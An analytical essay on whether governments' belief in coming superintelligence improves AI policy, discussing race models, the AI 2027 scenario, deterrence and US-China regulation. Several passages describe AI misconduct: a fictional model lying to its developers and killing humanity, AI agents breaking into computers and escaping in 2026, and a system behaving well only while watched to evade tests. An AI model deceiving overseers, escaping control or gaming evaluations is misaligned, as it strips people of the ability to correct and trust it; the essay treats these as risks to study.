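In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he was thankful that the Chinese government didn't seem very "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. He feared what it might do if it became convinced late and found itself far behind, because latecomers fare worse. His remark supports the view that believing early is better than believing late, but not that believing is better than not believing, since he was glad that Beijing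 wasn't convinced yet.

*AI 2027* tells a story in which China's leader is late to take AGI seriously. In "China Wakes Up", a chapter set in mid-2026, the general secretary has long preferred factories to software companies, but he gives in to advisers who warn him about AGI. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is six months behind the leading American company, OpenBrain. The government begins to merge the country's AI research and sends over 80 per cent of new chips to a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station. Some Party members discuss invading Taiwan. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in under two hours.

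OpenBrain's researchers later discover that their newest AI has been lying to them. They could go back to a weaker model, but China is only a few months behind. In one ending they press on, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the US government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who help build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. The committee then makes a deal with China's superintelligence, which is weaker and doesn't obey its makers.

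The story shows how late realisation could lead to haste, but its events are invented, so it isn't evidence that leaders would behave this way. The date when governments wake up also varies between tellings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the story's co-authors, puts it around early 2027 for both governments. In reality, Xi warned about loss of control in mid-2026, but Beijing hadn't visibly merged its AI companies by then and had been wary of buying American chips.

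### How belief could start a race

A leader who thinks superintelligence will give lasting power to whoever builds it first has a reason to skip precautions that take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

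Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, either can gain by cutting its own level slightly. A cut of 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning rather than losing is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. The cut also makes the team's AI slightly more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which it would do half the time anyway, so it loses 0.005.

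Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of 0.5 and leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. For *n* teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the equilibrium safety level is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls to 0.5, the two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

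The model also has versions in which the teams know more. With two teams and *µ* at 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In the model, a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks, so knowledge makes the race more dangerous. This is a weaker argument against the talks that Washington and Beijing began in 2026 than it seems, because governments, unlike the teams in the model, can make agreements, and they need information to check that the other side is keeping its word. Sharing methods for testing AI models also reveals less about who is ahead than sharing the results would.

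When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.25, giving it a 25 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.25, so the follower gains nothing by reducing its safety.

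A larger lead leaves more room for caution, which is a possible argument for American chip controls. Anthropic, which expects transformative AI by 2028, wants tighter controls and thinks they would also improve the chances of working with China on safety. But chip controls may also increase enmity. If the lead and enmity both double, the leader's safety level stays the same.

Every team in the model already knows how valuable the prize is. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence isn't in the race, so its disbelief should reduce the danger, though perhaps not by much, because companies can race without governments. The Wire China argues that the real race to AGI is between American companies. If five companies don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and *µ* and enmity are both 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Adding a sixth team for China raises it only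 to 83 per cent. Enmity matters far more, since the same five companies would take full precautions if it were only 0.2.

These percentages can help compare situations but not forecast, because nobody can measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also leaves out time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing gives safety researchers less time with AI at each level of ability. If the best models stayed at one level for four months instead of twelve, researchers would have a third of the time to learn how to control them before stronger ones appeared.

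*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case of enmity, in which leaders think coming second would be infinitely bad. They will then race however large the shared catastrophe might be. This follows mathematically, but human extinction would also destroy the country that came first. A government that considers coming second and extinction equally terrible has to compare how likely they are.

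### The case that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. It accepts those assumptions, which are that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other country's armed forces, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

If so, China would see an American project nearing success as a threat to its existence and might attack American data centres before it was finished. To outpace every rival, the AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving its developers little time to learn to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have a weapon stronger than the US military, and Congress and the courts would have little chance of restraining them.

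Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to have the last two numbers the wrong way round, but their explanation fits this order.)

With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because restraint by both countries is worth 10 points. If it were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50 per cent. If it were worth less than 2, each country would prefer to race even if it trusted the other completely. So the argument works only if leaders believe that winning the race would be very dangerous. A president who was sure that American engineers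 could control a superintelligence might not believe that.

Beliefs about the rival matter just as much. In another example, Washington thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad, so it builds one. If the true chance of China building one were 5 per cent, Washington would have been safer waiting. This is why it mattered that a commissioner told reporters China was "racing towards AGI" when the commission's own report didn't show it.

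*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The difficulty is checking that the other country complies. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Their view was more plausible in 2024, before AI was writing much of the ordinary software at Chinese and US companies. An inspector might now struggle to distinguish a company's normal software work from a forbidden project.

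### Why deterrence needs two believers

Deterrence offers another way to stop a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tried to dominate others through AI would have to expect rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would keep each country from trying, much as fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another.

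Governments disagree about what a data centre might produce, whereas nuclear powers agree about what a nuclear weapon does. Beijing would risk war by threatening a computing cluster in Texas only if it thought the models inside could become superintelligent. That belief would deter Washington only if Washington knew about it, though a secret belief might still lead to an attack.

The two governments would also need similar ideas of what to watch for. Chinese intelligence officers who expected AGI to come from embodied AI, as many Chinese researchers do, might watch robot factories while the breakthrough happened in software. American officers might mistake a routine coding project for the start of runaway self-improvement and recommend a strike on it.

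Katzke and Futerman suggest that such threats would be hard to keep stable. They describe three ways in which an American project might avoid provoking an attack. Beijing might not know what superintelligence would mean, but then Washington would have little reason to race. Washington might hide the project, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. Or Beijing might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that neither country could spare time for safety. If Chinese spies could instead copy the American model, Beijing wouldn't need to attack, but the American lead would be gone.

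### Four combinations of belief

The arguments about preparation, racing and deterrence give different predictions depending on which governments expect superintelligence.

| Who expects it | If early warning helps | If belief causes races | If deterrence works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both prepare in time | The worst case, unless they trust each other | Each is afraid to race |
| Neither | Neither is ready | Governments don't race, but companies may | Nobody makes threats |
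| Only Washington | Only the US is ready | The US races alone or against an imagined rival | Beijing makes no threat until it catches on |
| Only Beijing | Only China is ready | China races from behind | Washington doesn't take the threat seriously |

Superintelligence could still be developed if neither government believed in it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warns that developers who ignore safety may succeed first. If one of them did, both governments would have to start planning immediately, with no earlier preparation.

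If US leaders expect superintelligence and Chinese leaders don't, Americans may create the rival they fear by how they talk about it. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped in 2024 that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese leaders who read that have a reason to take superintelligence seriously and to assume that Americans will use it against them. Ball likewise thinks American officials shouldn't talk about winning the AI race as a way to secure permanent dominance.

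If Beijing expected superintelligence and Washington did not, China's own precautions would protect it poorly, because American companies have most of the computing power and could build a dangerous system first. Beijing would have to persuade Washington, catch up or use sabotage. Xi has appealed to Trump about human control of AI, as a worried leader in that position might, but he could have done so for ordinary diplomatic reasons.

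Real governments don't fit neatly into any row. In 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks dismissed a rapid take-off while Vice President Vance wondered aloud whether the country could pause AI development, leaving rivals to guess which of them the president listened to.

### What the record shows

A simple comparison of the two countries is evidence against the claim that foresight improves policy. Beijing required companies to get a licence before releasing chatbots to the public, though it showed no sign of believing in AGI. The Wire China reported in 2025 that the State Council had been working on a general AI law since mid-2023. Ben Buchanan expected AGI within a few years, but the administration he advised set up only voluntary tests of new models.

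Chinese licensing is better policy only if it makes dangerous AI less likely, and so far it has mainly controlled information. It may still help later, because regulators who can already block a product's release could fairly quickly start testing whether a model can escape human control. American officials would probably need a new law before they could do the same.

The Biden and Trump administrations make a fairer comparison because they governed the same country. Biden's testers were to look for models that could build other dangerous models, whereas Trump's June 2026 order, issued after his advisers had dismissed imminent AGI, covered only hacking. This suggests that officials' beliefs about AGI influence what they look for, even when those beliefs don't give them the power to act on what they find. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos had made hacking the most obvious danger by 2026, so Biden's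 officials might have concentrated on it too.

Events also seem to have changed policy more than predictions did. The companies that signed Trump's Accord promised to monitor their models' alignment only after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers over the summer. In China, a specialist quoted in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) considers Mythos the most important recent influence on Beijing's thinking about AI risk. In December 2025, Ball wanted talks on AI capabilities and how to test them. Something roughly similar happened nine months later, even though the president hadn't said that he expected superintelligence.

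Governments can learn from accidents as long as they survive them and have time to respond before the next one. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that trial and error would be too slow if AI compressed decades of progress into a few years. The events of 2026 don't show whether they are right, because the systems involved were still weak enough for people to stop.

Reading a forecast of superintelligence doesn't necessarily make a leader cautious. Vance had read *AI 2027*, and he doubted a pause because China might continue developing AI. The scenario's characters have the same doubt just before things go wrong.

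### Other explanations

Comparing China and the United States can't show whether anticipating superintelligence leads to better governance, because the two countries differ in many other ways. The Communist Party controls what people may publish, so it would regulate chatbots even if it were certain that AGI was impossible. Xi can also have a rule written without winning a vote. An American president who wants to stop companies from releasing dangerous models probably needs Congress to act, and the courts can overrule him.

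Industry influence could explain both why American officials talk more about AGI and why they regulate it less. The Wire China describes companies that predict AGI within years and then use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. An official who listens to them may come to expect AGI and oppose strict rules without either view causing the other. Anthropic's support for export controls only partly fits this explanation. The company is asking for more government action, but that action would hold back its Chinese competitors.

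It also matters who is ahead. International limits slow the leader down, so a country that trails has more to gain from them. This could explain why Beijing calls for global governance of AI while Trump rejects it, whatever either expects from the technology. It would support this explanation if Beijing lost interest in international limits once Chinese companies took the lead. The export restrictions that Beijing was reportedly considering in July 2026 fit this explanation, but they also fit others.

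Policy can also change beliefs. Officials who run tests on advanced models see what the models can do months before the public does, and some may begin to expect superintelligence as a result. If a researcher found that governments with good testing programmes also took superintelligence seriously, that alone wouldn't show which came first.

A better study would follow a dozen or more governments for years and record when their leaders changed their minds about superintelligence and what they did next. The results would still be hard to interpret, because leaders usually change their minds after an event, and the event itself can also change policy. If a president began to worry about superintelligence the week after an AI system shut down a hospital network, he would probably have tightened the rules that week even without the new worry.

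### Possible, near or beyond control

"Anticipating superintelligence" can mean believing that it is possible, that it is near, or that it may escape human control. A leader who believes only that it is possible has good reason to fund research and watch for progress, as China's planners do when they propose to "explore" general AI. Believing that it is near makes action urgent but doesn't determine what to do. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI and the legislators who proposed a ban on superintelligence both wanted to act soon, but they differed mainly on whether losing a race or the technology was the greater danger.

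The most worrying combination is a strong belief in the power of superintelligence and a weak belief in its danger. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams know exactly how risky their shortcuts are. Suppose instead that the two teams from the earlier example, with enmity at 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, think the chance of disaster is half what it really is. They then expect a 50 per cent chance of success even with no precautions. The apparent gain from cutting safety by 0.01 is at least 0.005 and the apparent loss is only 0.0025, so both teams keep cutting until they take no precautions. This raises the chance of disaster from 50 per cent in the original example to 100 per cent.

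A leader could worry about losing control of AI without believing that superintelligence is near, or even possible. The agents that escaped in 2026 were far from superintelligent, but they were reason enough for tests, reliable ways to shut systems down, and prompt warnings to other governments. These measures are less likely to start a race because they don't require a leader to believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. The specialist quoted by 80,000 Hours would begin with steps that each country takes in its own interest, because neither wants to lose control of its AI.

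Such measures might not be enough for a superintelligence. A test that catches today's agents misbehaving could miss a system clever enough to behave well while people are watching, and a government that thought such a system was 50 years away might not look for a better test in time.
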